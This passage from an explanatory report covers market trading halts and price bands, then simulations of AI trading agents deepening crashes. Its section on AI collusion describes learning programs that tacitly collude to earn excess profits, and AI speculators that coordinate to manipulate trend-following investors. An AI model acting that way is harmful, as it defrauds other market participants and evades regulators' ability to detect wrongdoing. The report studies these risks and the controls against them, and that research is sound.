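2. Set a band above and below the reference price. The bands are 5% away for large companies and busy funds, and 10% away for most other securities. Securities at $3 or less have different bands, and the bands for large companies double in the last 25 minutes of the day.
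3. Prevent trades outside the bands.
4. If the lowest offer reaches the lower band, or the highest bid reaches the upper band, begin a "limit state" of up to 15 seconds. Trading can continue inside the bands.
5. If traders accept or cancel the orders at the band within 15 seconds, go back to normal. Otherwise pause the security everywhere for five minutes, then reopen it with an auction on its main exchange.

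For example, a large company with a reference price of $25 has bands at $23.75 and $26.25. Bad news comes out, and sellers cut their prices until 2,000 shares are on offer at $23.75. If buyers take all 2,000 within 15 seconds and the next offer is at $23.80, trading continues. If any of those shares are still on offer after 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

Suppose instead that the price drifts down and averages $24.60 over five minutes. That is 1.6% below the old reference, so the reference becomes $24.60 and the bands move to $23.37 and $25.83. A share can therefore lose a lot of its value in an afternoon without a pause if it falls slowly, but it can't trade at one cent a few minutes after trading at $40, as Accenture did in 2010.

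There were 97,195 limit states in 2025, and 10,763 of them, about 11%, led to a pause. That is about 43 pauses a day, most of them in the shares of smaller companies. In most limit states, 15 seconds was long enough for somebody to trade or for the seller to reconsider.

### August 2015: funds without a reliable price

On Monday 24 August 2015 there were 1,278 trading pauses, about 30 times the daily average for 2025. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Most such products are funds that hold shares or bonds and whose own shares trade on an exchange.

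Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of what it owns, as they do with index futures. That morning, prices were falling fast, and safeguards meant to prevent a disorderly sell-off kept nearly half of the shares the funds owned from trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened.

Suppose a fund owns one share in each of two companies, and each share was worth $50 on Friday. On Monday the first stock opens at $46 and the second doesn't open. If the second share is also worth $46, the fund is worth $92, but if it is worth $40, the fund is worth $86. A market maker who doesn't know what the second share is worth, and can't sell it as a hedge, might bid only $84 for the fund. An investor who has told a broker to sell the fund at any price will get $84.

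Missing prices were only part of the problem. A large fund that tracks Nasdaq-listed companies also swung violently, although all of Nasdaq's stocks had opened on schedule. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, SEC economists Gerig and Murphy (2016) looked for differences between the funds that paused and those that didn't. Of the 926 funds they studied, 231 paused, most of them in the first 15 minutes of trading, even though in 2015 the bands were twice as wide at the start of the day as they were later.

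The researchers ranked the funds on several measures and compared the top quarter with the bottom quarter. Funds with the biggest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest. Funds whose order books had shrunk most were five times as likely to pause as those whose books had shrunk least. The biggest difference was between funds that normally followed the S&P 500 most closely and those that followed it least, with the first group 21 times as likely to pause. One probable reason is that investors in a hurry to get out of the whole market sell the funds that resemble it most.

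On 24 August, a fund's size and its usual trading volume and order book depth did not predict whether trading in it would pause. Choosing a fund that was normally easy to sell therefore did not protect investors from a pause.

The pauses then delayed the correction of some prices. Trading in one fund of low-volatility S&P 500 shares paused 35 seconds after the market opened and restarted at 9:36:00. It paused again at 9:36:15, 9:42:15 and 9:48:15, each time after exactly 15 seconds of trading. The auctions had evidently restarted trading at a price where buyers and sellers still didn't balance. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC’s Aug. 24 Data Dump*, notes that about 60% of the day's pauses came while prices were rising back from their lows.

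About 80% of exchange-traded products did not pause, but the exchange still thought the restart needed work. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* describes two changes: a wider range of prices for the reopening auction, and an automatic extension of the pause if buy and sell orders still don't match.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

After Chinese share prices swung wildly in 2015, the country's securities regulator introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. A 5% fall from the previous close in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the day.

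The index fell through both thresholds on 4 January, the first day of the new rule. After the 15-minute halt, its loss grew from 5% to 7% in seven minutes. On 7 January it fell through both again, and the whole session, including the halt, lasted half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

The two thresholds were so close together that ordinary price movements could easily have carried the index from one to the other. If prices wander at random after the restart, the chance of falling another g% is roughly:

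P = 2N(−g / (σ√h))

Here σ is the index's volatility over a full trading day, in per cent, h is the fraction of the day remaining, and N is the same normal probability as in the portfolio insurance formula. With a volatility of 3% and half the day left, a gap of two percentage points gives a 35% chance of closing the market. A gap of six points, like the one between the lower US thresholds, gives about 0.5%. About a third of China's midday halts would therefore have become closures even if nobody had panicked.

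The speed of the fall is harder to explain by chance. Under the same assumptions, the index had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling two more percentage points within seven minutes. If volatility had doubled to 6%, the chance would still have been 1 in 20. A market that has just lost 5% may well be more than twice as volatile as usual, so these odds don't prove that the rule caused the rush, but they make that explanation worth taking seriously.

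### Why people might sell before a halt

The magnet effect is the idea that prices move faster as they get close to a halt. Chen and colleagues explain it with a model of two investors who disagree about what shares are worth. The optimist borrows money to buy extra shares. This is safe enough while the market is open, because the optimist can sell some of them whenever prices fall. If the market closes, the optimist can't sell and might be unable to repay the loan, so the optimist has to be out of debt by the time trading stops. That means selling the extra shares to the only buyer, the pessimist, who will pay only what the pessimist thinks they are worth.

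In a simple version of the model, the price while the market is open is a weighted average of the two valuations:

1/S = w/A + (1 − w)/B

If an optimist values a stock at 100, a pessimist values it at 98, and the optimist owns 90% of their combined wealth, the price is 99.80. When the market closes, the price has to drop to the pessimist's valuation of 98, a fall of 1.8% not caused by news. If the two investors were equally wealthy, the price would start at 98.99 and fall by only 1%. The effect is larger when pessimists hold less of the wealth, which surprised Chen and colleagues.

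The optimist anticipates this and starts selling before the market reaches the threshold, which pushes prices closer to it. In the main calculation, shares have an underlying volatility of 3% a day and the market closes after a 5% fall. A quarter of the way through the day, volatility near the threshold reaches 6%, whereas without a circuit breaker it would never go much above 3.2%. The circuit breaker makes days with a price range above 6.5% rarer, but it makes days with a range of 4.5 to 6.5% more common. A regulator who looked only at the days with the widest ranges would probably judge the rule a success.

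The model probably makes halts look worse than they are, because it leaves out most of the problems a halt is supposed to fix, including faulty programs, confusion about prices and buyers who need time to arrive. Its halt also lasts until the end of the day, which is much closer to China's 7% rule than to a 15-minute pause. In the published version, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) conclude that circuit breakers can make investors better or worse off overall, depending on how much trading spreads risk sensibly and how much is speculation on mistaken beliefs.

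They also tested the model on trades in E-Mini futures from 2013 to 2020, as Vereckey describes in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. Prices became more volatile as the market approached its next threshold, and the increase accelerated near the threshold. Sharp falls became more likely relative to sharp rises, and trading volume was unusually high. All of this fits the model, but markets are usually more volatile after a big fall anyway, and it's hard to separate that from the effect of an approaching halt.

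The Chinese evidence suggests that traders rushed to finish trades of any kind, including purchases. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of shares that rose to their own price ceilings while the rest of the market collapsed. By one measure, those ceilings attracted prices six times as strongly once the index was within 3% of a market-wide halt. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to steady the market and made prices slower to adjust to news.

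### Four halts in ten days

In 2016 a subcommittee advising the SEC looked at China's trading halts and recommended raising the first US threshold back to 10%. The SEC left it at 7%. The threshold went untested until March 2020, when the market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading four times during the COVID-19 pandemic.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
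| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. More than 9,000 securities stopped trading promptly each time. All S&P 500 stocks resumed trading within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. On the three days with early halts, the opening and reopening auctions together handled about as many shares as opening auctions had in January, so the halts did not deter traders from using the auctions.

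Quoted prices were also less volatile after trading restarted. The group concluded that volatility was then close to its January level, but its detailed figures support that mainly for exchange-traded funds. For company shares, volatility settled at about the level of the surrounding weeks, which were also turbulent.

This is good evidence that the halt mechanism worked, but weaker evidence that the halts were needed. The group could not compare these days with the same days without a halt, and it was judging the exchanges' own rules. On 16 March the halt came one second after the opening, before most S&P 500 shares had traded on their main exchange, so the rule effectively moved that day's opening to 9:45. Chen told Vereckey that the data had "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the threshold, and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

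The Working Group also rejected the magnet effect, the idea that thresholds attract prices. It reasoned that if they did, the index should have reached the next threshold each time. Instead, the index fell 6.07% on 11 March and then turned back, and on the four days with halts it kept falling after the restart but never reached the 13% threshold. But those four days could not have settled the question either way. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, which left traders hardly any time to react to an approaching threshold, and the index came within one percentage point of 13% only once.

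Other researchers found that prices did move faster near the thresholds, though apparently not because of a rush to sell. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that the falls in New York accelerated towards 7%. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, by Dong, Chen and colleagues, found the same acceleration across nine halts in six countries that month, but trading volume mostly fell. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, published by the exchanges' international trade body, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the US halts.

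Prices that fall faster on lower volume suggest a shortage of buyers more than an excess of sellers, plausibly because someone who expects a halt within minutes has little reason to buy before it. But the lower volume conflicts with the surge in trading that Chen and colleagues predict and report for the E-Mini, and the disagreement is unresolved.

The best sign that the halts did some good is that investors afterwards bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found this and a rise in volume, but also found that volatility and spreads were higher immediately after trading restarted.

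### When waiting helps

A halt in one market can leave traders elsewhere without a price they need. In March 2020, E-Mini futures could fall no more than 5% overnight, while a market-wide halt in shares required a 7% fall. The futures hit their limit before the stock market opened on 9, 12 and 16 March, so share traders could not use the futures price to judge how much further the market might fall. On the exchanges' recommendation, CME raised the overnight limit to 7% in October 2020. It also began reopening its futures five minutes before shares after a market-wide halt, to give share traders a current price.

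CME's staff in Chicago also learned of each halt in New York on a conference call. They then stopped futures trading by hand, about a minute after share trading had stopped. Traders exchanged around 4,400 futures and options contracts in those gaps. That is a small number, but a one-minute gap can matter, because the E-Mini's worst fall in 2010 took less than four minutes.

Pausing a single share can also protect other shares. Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, found that a pause might not improve trading in the paused share, but helped stop poor trading conditions from spreading when the market was falling. In August 2015, by contrast, halts made funds harder to value because share prices were missing. A pause probably helps when disorderly trading in one share is affecting others, but not when traders need that share's price to value other investments.

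How trading restarts after a halt matters as much as the halt itself. By March 2020, two of the main exchanges for funds automatically extended a reopening auction if orders were badly out of balance, but Nasdaq did not. Funds on those two exchanges were less likely to pause again within five or 30 minutes. The comparison isn't perfect, because the exchanges listed different funds. Nasdaq has since adopted the same approach.

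Chen recommends setting thresholds in proportion to a market's normal volatility. By that standard, China, where share prices usually move more, needed wider thresholds than the US but chose narrower ones. He also advises regulators to look for direct signs of disorder instead of relying on price alone. That would avoid halting a market where prices are falling only because of terrible news, but traders would find halts harder to predict. Most exchanges still use price, and South Korea's main index set off its circuit breaker twice on 23 June 2026, according to Saxo's *Options Brief* (2026).

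Even with a sensible threshold, a halt is useful only if something can change during it. A few seconds may be enough when the buyers are programs and the price is plainly wrong. Fifteen minutes can bring in investors who need time to decide, but in March 2020 nobody could learn in that time how bad the pandemic would be.

The main recent change to the US rules covers overnight trading, when there are likely to be few buyers. Some exchanges have permission to trade shares almost around the clock on weekdays, and the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) adds price bands between 9:00 p.m. and 4:00 a.m., due to start on 6 December 2026. The lower band is normally 20% below the lower of a share's official close and its last price at 7:45 p.m., and the upper band is 20% above the higher of the two. A share that closed at $40 and was trading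 at $42 at 7:45 p.m. could therefore trade overnight between $32.00 and $50.40.

Trading in a share will not pause automatically when its price reaches one of these bands. The share's main exchange can halt trading if the bands are interfering with fair pricing, but trading then stays halted until the overnight session ends and more people are available to trade. The exchanges call this arrangement temporary and plan to revise it once they have data on overnight trading. They left the daytime bands unchanged after reviewing the 2025 figures.

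## AI trading agents: experiments and early use

The selling programs of 1987 and 2010 set only the amount or the pace of a sale. An AI trading agent can set both and choose what to trade. Its owner may have told it little more than to make money without taking big risks.

Mistakes are harder to recognise when an AI agent picks the trade, because nobody has an intended position to compare with the screen. In 2022 the Citigroup trader found the error because the risk screen did not match the position the trader had intended. An agent's owner can see that a trade is large or is losing money, but a sale based on a misread news story looks the same as a sale made for a good reason.

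An agent's behaviour can also change when nobody at the firm has touched it. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) describes a hypothetical hedge fund that uses another company's language model to turn news into trading signals. If the supplier upgrades that model, the fund's trades can change even though no single part of its system is broken. A rule that requires testing after every substantial change won't prompt a firm to test if it doesn't know about the change.

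Agents built on language models are slow by the standards of modern markets. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) timed TradingAgents, a research design in which copies of a model play analysts, managers and traders, at about four minutes per decision. An order through a Chicago pit in 1989 took about three seconds. These agents can't compete in races that last millionths of a second. The main worry is that many of them will make the same decision within the same few minutes.

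### Who was using them by late 2026

Robinhood, a US broker for small investors, had reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena. That is a lot for a new product, but the count doesn't show how much money the agents control or how often they trade without asking the owner first, both of which matter more to the market.

Professional firms appear to have been more cautious. In *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, drew on a review by an industry standards body to say in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly (Breeden, 2026). Seers (2026) reported a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey which found that 52% of finance firms were already using agentic AI. The two findings are compatible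 because the survey covers finance firms in general and counts agents that summarise documents as well as those that trade.

Information about how firms control their agents is patchy. Aldridge and Krawciw looked at 75 large US money managers that disclosed using AI in their regulatory filings, and 24 of them reported a formal policy for governing it. The others may have controls they did not describe. The same paper cites a LinkedIn poll in which 88% of finance professionals had no working governance framework for agentic AI, but the poll was open to anyone, so it is weak evidence about the industry.

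Researchers' published designs are easier to check. Wang and Saxena examined 15 of them, seven of which had released their code. None of the seven enforced a cap on positions or losses outside the language model. These are prototypes that produce trading decisions or test them on old prices, so the omission is less reckless than it sounds. But anyone who connects one to a brokerage account has to add the limits. The broker would still be legally required to check orders, but those checks are meant to catch orders that are too big or plainly wrong. An order for 300 shares is neither, even if it is one of hundreds.

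### Collusion without an agreement

Some research on AI trading concerns programs that learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. These programs try different actions, record the profit from each, and gradually favour the most profitable. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji put several of them into a simulated market, each with private information about what an asset was worth. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate, but they learned to make more money than traders competing with one another would.

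An invented example shows where the extra profit comes from. Two programs each have information showing that a share priced at $50.00 is worth $51.20. Every 100 shares they buy raises the price by one cent, and for simplicity both pay the final price.

| What the programs do | Shares bought | Final price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 each | $50.80 | $1,600 each |
| Both hold back | 3,000 each | $50.60 | $1,800 each |
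| One holds back, the other doesn't | 3,000 and 4,500 | $50.75 | $1,350 and $2,025 |

Both programs earn more if both hold back, but each could earn $225 more in a single round by buying 4,500 shares. Suppose each program has learned to compete hard for two rounds whenever the price rises further than expected. A program that buys too much then gains $225 once but loses $200 in each of the next two rounds, so it does better by holding back. Aldridge and Krawciw list this price-trigger strategy as one of two ways the simulated programs reached collusive profits. The programs don't need to exchange messages because each responds to the price.

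This works only if a program can tell from the price that the other one has bought too much. Random buying and selling by other investors blurs that signal. The second route doesn't depend on the signal, because it results from a flaw in how the programs learn, which the researchers call over-pruning.

Suppose random buying by other investors pushes the price up by another 60 cents just as the programs trade. A program that bought 4,000 shares in competition now loses $800, while one that held back with 3,000 breaks even. After a few such results, the first program may stop trying large trades and so never learn that they are usually profitable. If all the programs learn in the same way, they all trade too cautiously and, as a result, all earn more. Other investors lose in either case, because prices reflect less of what the informed traders know and the market becomes less liquid.

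Regulators would find this hard to prosecute. In the 1980s FBI agents could tape Chicago traders talking to each other, but two programs that have learned to hold back leave no conversation to tape. Investigators wouldn't find evidence that the programs' owners intended this, either.

It is less clear how often this would happen outside a simulation. These programs need a great many repetitions of similar situations to learn such habits, and real markets change while they are learning. A new competitor could also profit from the mispricing they leave behind. A language-model agent in a retail account mostly applies what its model learned earlier from text, so these results don't transfer to it directly.

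Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presents later research by Dou and Goldstein on informed AI speculators that can plan several steps ahead. This added foresight could allow a different kind of trade, in which the speculators coordinate to manipulate investors who buy because prices have risen.

In another invented case, a program buys 10,000 shares of a company and pushes the price from $100 to $101, paying $100.50 a share on average. Trend-following investors notice the rise and buy, which takes the price to $102.50. The program then sells its shares at an average of $102 and makes $15,000. The trend followers are left with shares that cost them more than $101 each. A program that considered only the next trade would have no reason to buy at $100.50.

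Human speculators can do this too, and economists had described the strategy by 1990. The new finding is that programs converge on it on their own when enough of the market follows trends. The result doesn't hold everywhere. In a related study of bubbles that Aldridge and Krawciw summarise, learning programs rode a bubble together in some markets, which made prices less stable, and failed to coordinate in others, which made prices more stable.

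### Four hundred agents in a falling market

Language-model agents could also do harm by selling when prices fall, even without any strategy. Wang and Saxena tested this in September 2026. They first recorded how three language models responded to market conditions, then let hundreds of simulated agents with those responses trade one stock.

In the first stage, each model received 108 market descriptions, three times each. Each description gave the recent share prices of one of three large companies and a current holding of 300 shares, which had either just been bought or were already down 3%. Half also included an unconfirmed report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts. The model had to reply with an order to buy or sell a number of shares, or to hold.

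| Model | Response to price changes alone | Sold after the bad report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall, if already losing money | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Bought in up to 67% of cases with a new position, sold in up to 33% if losing money | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Never traded | 77% |

When a model sold after the bad report, it sold all or nearly all of the shares.

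The simulated market ran for one hour, second by second, with a single stock worth $100 a share. Besides the agents, it contained "value traders", who bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100. Each agent managed 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, at staggered times. It bought or sold at the frequencies recorded for its model.

The researchers then had an outside seller sell 220,000 shares in five minutes, or about 733 a second. The price has to fall until the value traders are buying at the same rate:

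fall = 733 / 80 = $9.17

In the simulation without any agents, the price fell 9.2%, close to the fall in the real crash of 2010. For a smaller sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, the same calculation gives a fall of $2.50, and the simulated fall was 2.6%. The size of these basic falls therefore depends almost entirely on how eagerly the value traders are assumed to buy.

The next table shows the average deepest fall when 400 agents were also in the market.

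| Agents | Small sale | Large sale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 Luna | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 Gemini | 4.6% | 10.8% |
| 400 DeepSeek | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| 400, with the three models mixed | 4.9% | 12.8% |

Together, 400 agents own 120,000 shares. If they all sold at an even pace over four minutes while the large sale was still running, they would add 500 shares a second, and the price would fall by about 15.4%. The simulated DeepSeek agents caused a larger fall, presumably because their sales were bunched. Most of them started selling only once their positions were losing money, which happened to all of them at around the same time.

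The agents' owners also did badly. In the large crash, the 400 DeepSeek agents sold 66% of their owners' shares for at least 5% less than they were worth, and the owners ended 6.9% behind someone who had kept their shares. The price recovered, so nearly all of this loss was avoidable.

Luna's agents made no difference because Luna did not trade on price changes. But this behavior depended on the instructions as well as the model. In another test, each agent was instructed, in one added sentence, to act for one of five types of investor, such as a cautious retiree or a momentum trader, who buys when prices rise and sells when they fall. With that sentence added, 400 Luna agents deepened the large crash from 9.2% to 12.7%, and the small sale led to a fall of at least 5% in every run. A finding that Luna was safe under the original instructions would therefore not have held under the new ones.

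Faster agents made the crash worse. When the DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four, the large fall reached 35.9%. When each agent decided at its own interval of one to ten minutes, the fall was 13.3%. When an agent split its sale into four orders, as an execution algorithm would, the fall was 11.2%. In the last two cases, the same decision had a smaller effect because the selling was spread over more time.

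### Limits outside the model

Wang and Saxena then added two controls that operated independently of the language model. A freeze stopped all the agents' orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. A hard limit capped each agent's position at 300 shares and stopped the agent from trading once it had lost 3% of the value of a full position. Either control reduced the large crash with DeepSeek agents from 17.3% to 9.2%, the same as with no agents. In the small sale, the freeze removed the whole effect, while the hard limit left a fall of 3.3%.

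The hard limit worked so well partly because the DeepSeek agents mostly sold once they were losing about 3%, which is just when the limit stopped them. After the bad report, agents sold before they had lost anything, and the average fall was still 3.6% with hard limits alone. The freeze reduced it to 1.1%.

When the researchers replaced the limit with a stop-loss order, which sells the position at a 3% loss instead of stopping the agent, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. Each round of sales set off the next, as in October 1987, but this time g in the earlier formula was 1 or more. The instruction "Limit losses to 3%" is therefore ambiguous, because it can mean either of these rules, and they have opposite effects on the market.

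Price bands like those on US exchanges helped less than controls on the agents. The bands paused trading about twice in each run of the large crash, but the price still fell 12.9% with DeepSeek agents. The agents' orders arrived over several minutes, so the bands moved down along with the price.

The freeze also interrupted trading on quiet days. It took effect when the price fell by more than three times its normal variation over a minute, which in the simulation is less than 25 cents on a $100 share. The agents' own trades could set it off. In a calm hour, 400 DeepSeek agents caused 0.6 freezes on average and 400 Gemini agents caused 2.4, so the Gemini agents would have been unable to trade for about 24 minutes of the hour. Sudden price moves are more common in real markets than in the simulation, so real agents would probably freeze more often. Raising the threshold to five times normal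 variation reduced false alarms and still prevented most of the harm.

The researchers tested whether freezing an agent would trap its owner in a falling stock by making the share's true value drop by 8%, so that selling was the right decision. Without controls, 400 agents all acted on the news within four minutes and pushed the price 9.6 to 11.1% below the new value. Although the agents were right about the news, their owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind people who had held on. With both controls, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

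### What the simulation cannot show

These results compare a market with agents with a market without them, not agents with people. Some human owners of those 120,000 shares would have sold too, as small investors did through stop-loss orders in 2010. To learn whether agents are worse than the investors they replace, the researchers would have had to include human decisions in the same market.

The value traders are also simplified, because they never run out of money, become frightened or wait for a better price. Many buyers did all of those things in 1987 and 2010, so a real crash might be deeper. It could also be shallower, because the simulation leaves out new buyers drawn in by low prices. Halving the number of value traders roughly doubled the basic crash to 18.4%, and DeepSeek agents deepened it to 31.6%. Doubling the original number reduced those figures to 4.6% and 8.6%. The agents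 made the crash worse in each case, but its size depends mostly on the assumptions.

The agents' behaviour is also based on only nine answers for each combination of price change, news and position. Repeated resampling of those answers mostly gave falls of 15.8 to 18.1% for the large crash, so that result is fairly reliable. The results for small shocks are much less reliable. With 800 Gemini agents, the small sale caused a fall of at least 5% in anywhere from none to all of the runs, depending on which answers were sampled.

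In most runs the simulated agents followed a table of recorded answers instead of having a language model make each decision. The researchers ran one live check, with 10,003 separate calls to Luna, and the market crashed as often as it did with the table. That check covered selling after a bad report, but not DeepSeek's tendency to sell when prices fall, which produced the 17.3%.

The simulation is good evidence that a crowd of similar agents can deepen a crash, and that simple limits can prevent it. It doesn't show how likely such a crash is. Its 400 agents equal only about one in every 375 of Robinhood's agentic accounts, but each held $30,000 of the same thinly traded stock, used the same model and had the same instructions. Real accounts will usually be spread over many stocks, and a heavily traded stock could absorb far more selling.

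### How alike are different models?

Agents that run on different models might disagree enough to trade with each other, and the recorded answers partly support this. When they saw only price changes, one model sold, one often bought, and one did nothing, so with a mixed population the large crash deepened to 12.8% instead of 17.3%. After the bad report, though, all three models usually sold everything, so having several suppliers would have done little to protect the market.

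Other studies that Wang and Saxena cite also found that models resemble each other. Stock-price predictions from eight language models tended to move together. In a simulated market, language-model traders that had read the same misleading commentary mispriced the asset together, and the more capable models acted more alike. In a prediction market, ten AI forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones.

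The last figure is worth unpacking. If n forecasters make errors with an average correlation of ρ, the usual formula for the number of independent forecasters they are worth is:

N = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten forecasters are worth 1.4 independent ones when the correlation ρ is about 0.68. At that correlation, even a thousand forecasters would be worth less than 1.5 independent ones. Adding more agents would make a market appear to contain many opinions but would add hardly any new judgment.

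If capable models agree because they are right, their trades should move prices closer to the true value. But in the simulated fall in value, agents agreed on a correct reading of the news and still pushed the price much too far. Sellers need buyers, who are hard to find when nearly everyone reaches the same conclusion at once.

There is also evidence that language models herd less than people do. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) took a type of experiment that economists had run with human traders and repeated it with language models. Each participant gets a private hint about an asset's value, sees what earlier participants did, and then chooses whether to trade. Participants herd when they ignore their own hint and copy the others. The models relied on their own hints more than the people had, which suggests that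 AI advice might lead to fewer bubbles. But models explicitly told to maximise profit could be led to herd when copying others was the best choice.

In the Federal Reserve experiment, every participant has a different hint, so a model that relies on its own information behaves differently from the other participants. In the crash simulation, all the agents see the same price and news, so they can all sell within four minutes without copying each other, as the users of portfolio insurance did in 1987. Models might therefore be less prone to panic than people but still be dangerous in large numbers, if the people they replace would have disagreed with each other.

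Real agents are probably somewhere in between. Owners give them different instructions and hold different shares, but many agents read the same public news. A useful next experiment would vary how much information the agents have in common and include human traders in the same market. The results might change with each new model, so supervisors would have to repeat the test each time.

### What supervisors have said

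In May 2024, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, described a possible future in which neural networks had replaced human traders. His *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) discussed two ways in which firms' use of AI models could endanger financial stability. According to Global Trading's piece of the same name, he worried that programs trading on a stock's value could make markets "more brittle and highly correlated", and that programs trading on other people's orders could learn to amplify shocks.

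On 15 October 2025 Hall told MPs on the Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time. The journalist Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that he named herding as a possible risk, along with closer links between important markets such as UK government bonds. He said that if the Bank became worried, it would normally speak to the firms first and then to regulators.

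The committee later accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach. Breeden rejected this in a letter to its chair on 1 April 2026 (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). She said the Bank was working with other countries' authorities to find out how AI agents might affect trading. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) adds that the tests would focus on herding.

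Breeden went further in her speech of 30 June, warning that agents might amplify volatility if they responded to the same triggers in the same way, especially if their objectives had drifted from the original ones. The Bank was running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding. The simulations could also help test remedies, such as making an agent's objectives take account of public policy.

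Breeden suggested investigating another possible remedy, a kill switch or circuit breaker that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She did not say whether it would stop everyone or only the agents. Stopping everyone is close to what market-wide circuit breakers already do. A switch for agents alone would leave people free to buy, but exchanges would need a reliable way to tell which orders came from agents. The switch would also stop any agents that were buying, as Gemini's sometimes did in the simulation.

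Breeden also thought it "unlikely to be realistic" to have a person approve everything agents do. An agent that reconsiders its position every four minutes makes about 97 decisions in a New York trading day. If one in ten led to a trade, its owner would get nine or ten approval requests a day, and might soon treat them as Citigroup's traders treated pop-up warnings. Breeden suggested that firms and regulators might need more sophisticated governance and accountability, but did not say what these would be.

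That same month, Democrats on the U.S. House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC chairman 13 questions about AI trading agents at brokers, according to Wang and Saxena. The questions covered herding and correlated trading decisions. At the end of September, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

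Hall warned in a speech at a quantitative finance workshop on 11 November ("Principals and Agents", listed on the Bank of England's *Speeches* page) that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). This is compatible with what he told MPs thirteen months earlier, because he was describing what agents could do, not what they had done. The warning about collusion also matches the simulations by Dou and his colleagues more closely than any research findings about retail accounts.

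The Financial Policy Committee as a whole addressed AI agents on 26 November. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) stated that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to align and control individual agents and groups of interacting agents. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee looked at what might happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information, and warned that they could add to volatility and to pressure on liquidity. The summary of the Bank's report gives more prominence to cyberattacks and to firms' dependence on the same technology suppliers. In June, Breeden had likewise called AI's cyber capabilities her most immediate concern, ahead of trading agents.

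## When handing over judgment makes a system fragile

People handed over a different task in each case, and different things went wrong.

| Case | Task handed over | What experts had predicted | What failed | What contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago futures, 1992–2015 | Pairing orders, then quoting prices | No liquid market without a pit | An early matching rule let one huge order take nearly all the trades | The exchange shared trades in proportion to order size |
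| Bund futures, 1990–98 | Pairing orders | Pits are best for the busiest contracts | London's market emptied within months | Traders moved to Frankfurt |
| New York Stock Exchange, from 2006 | Pairing most orders | A machine could not do a specialist's job | Specialists could not keep up, and spreads widened | A slower mode for sharp price moves, and a redesign in 2008 |
| October 1987 | How much to sell as prices fell | Critics feared a rout; the inventors expected no crash | Funds had far more to sell than dealers could buy | Central bank support, bank loans and share buybacks |
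| May 2010 | The pace of one sale, and most quoting | Similar strategies might fail together | Buyers withdrew, and some shares traded at one cent | A five-second pause, then cancelled trades |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Splitting and sending orders | The firm's own review found its controls adequate | Retired code made 4 million trades | Nothing automatic; the trading lasted 45 minutes |
| Citigroup, 2022 | Splitting and timing orders | Auditors warned about overridden alerts | A trader dismissed the warnings on a mistaken $444 billion order | Hard blocks, a slow algorithm and the trader |
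| China's circuit breaker, 2016 | When to stop trading | Economists disagreed about whether halts calm markets | The market closed early twice in four days | The regulator suspended the rule |
| AI trading agents, 2026 (simulated) | What to trade, when and how much | Officials warned of herding | 400 similar agents deepened a 9.2% fall to 17.3% | A freeze or a position limit outside the model |

Machines in Chicago and Frankfurt at first only matched buy and sell orders, and the markets kept working despite the sceptics' predictions. The worst trouble came when programs also decided how much to sell, how fast to sell it or whether to keep quoting prices. Experts who predicted that a machine could not do a trader's ordinary work were mostly wrong. The better warnings, in 1987 and early 2010, were about what would happen if many firms did the same thing at once.

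### Similar decisions and falling prices

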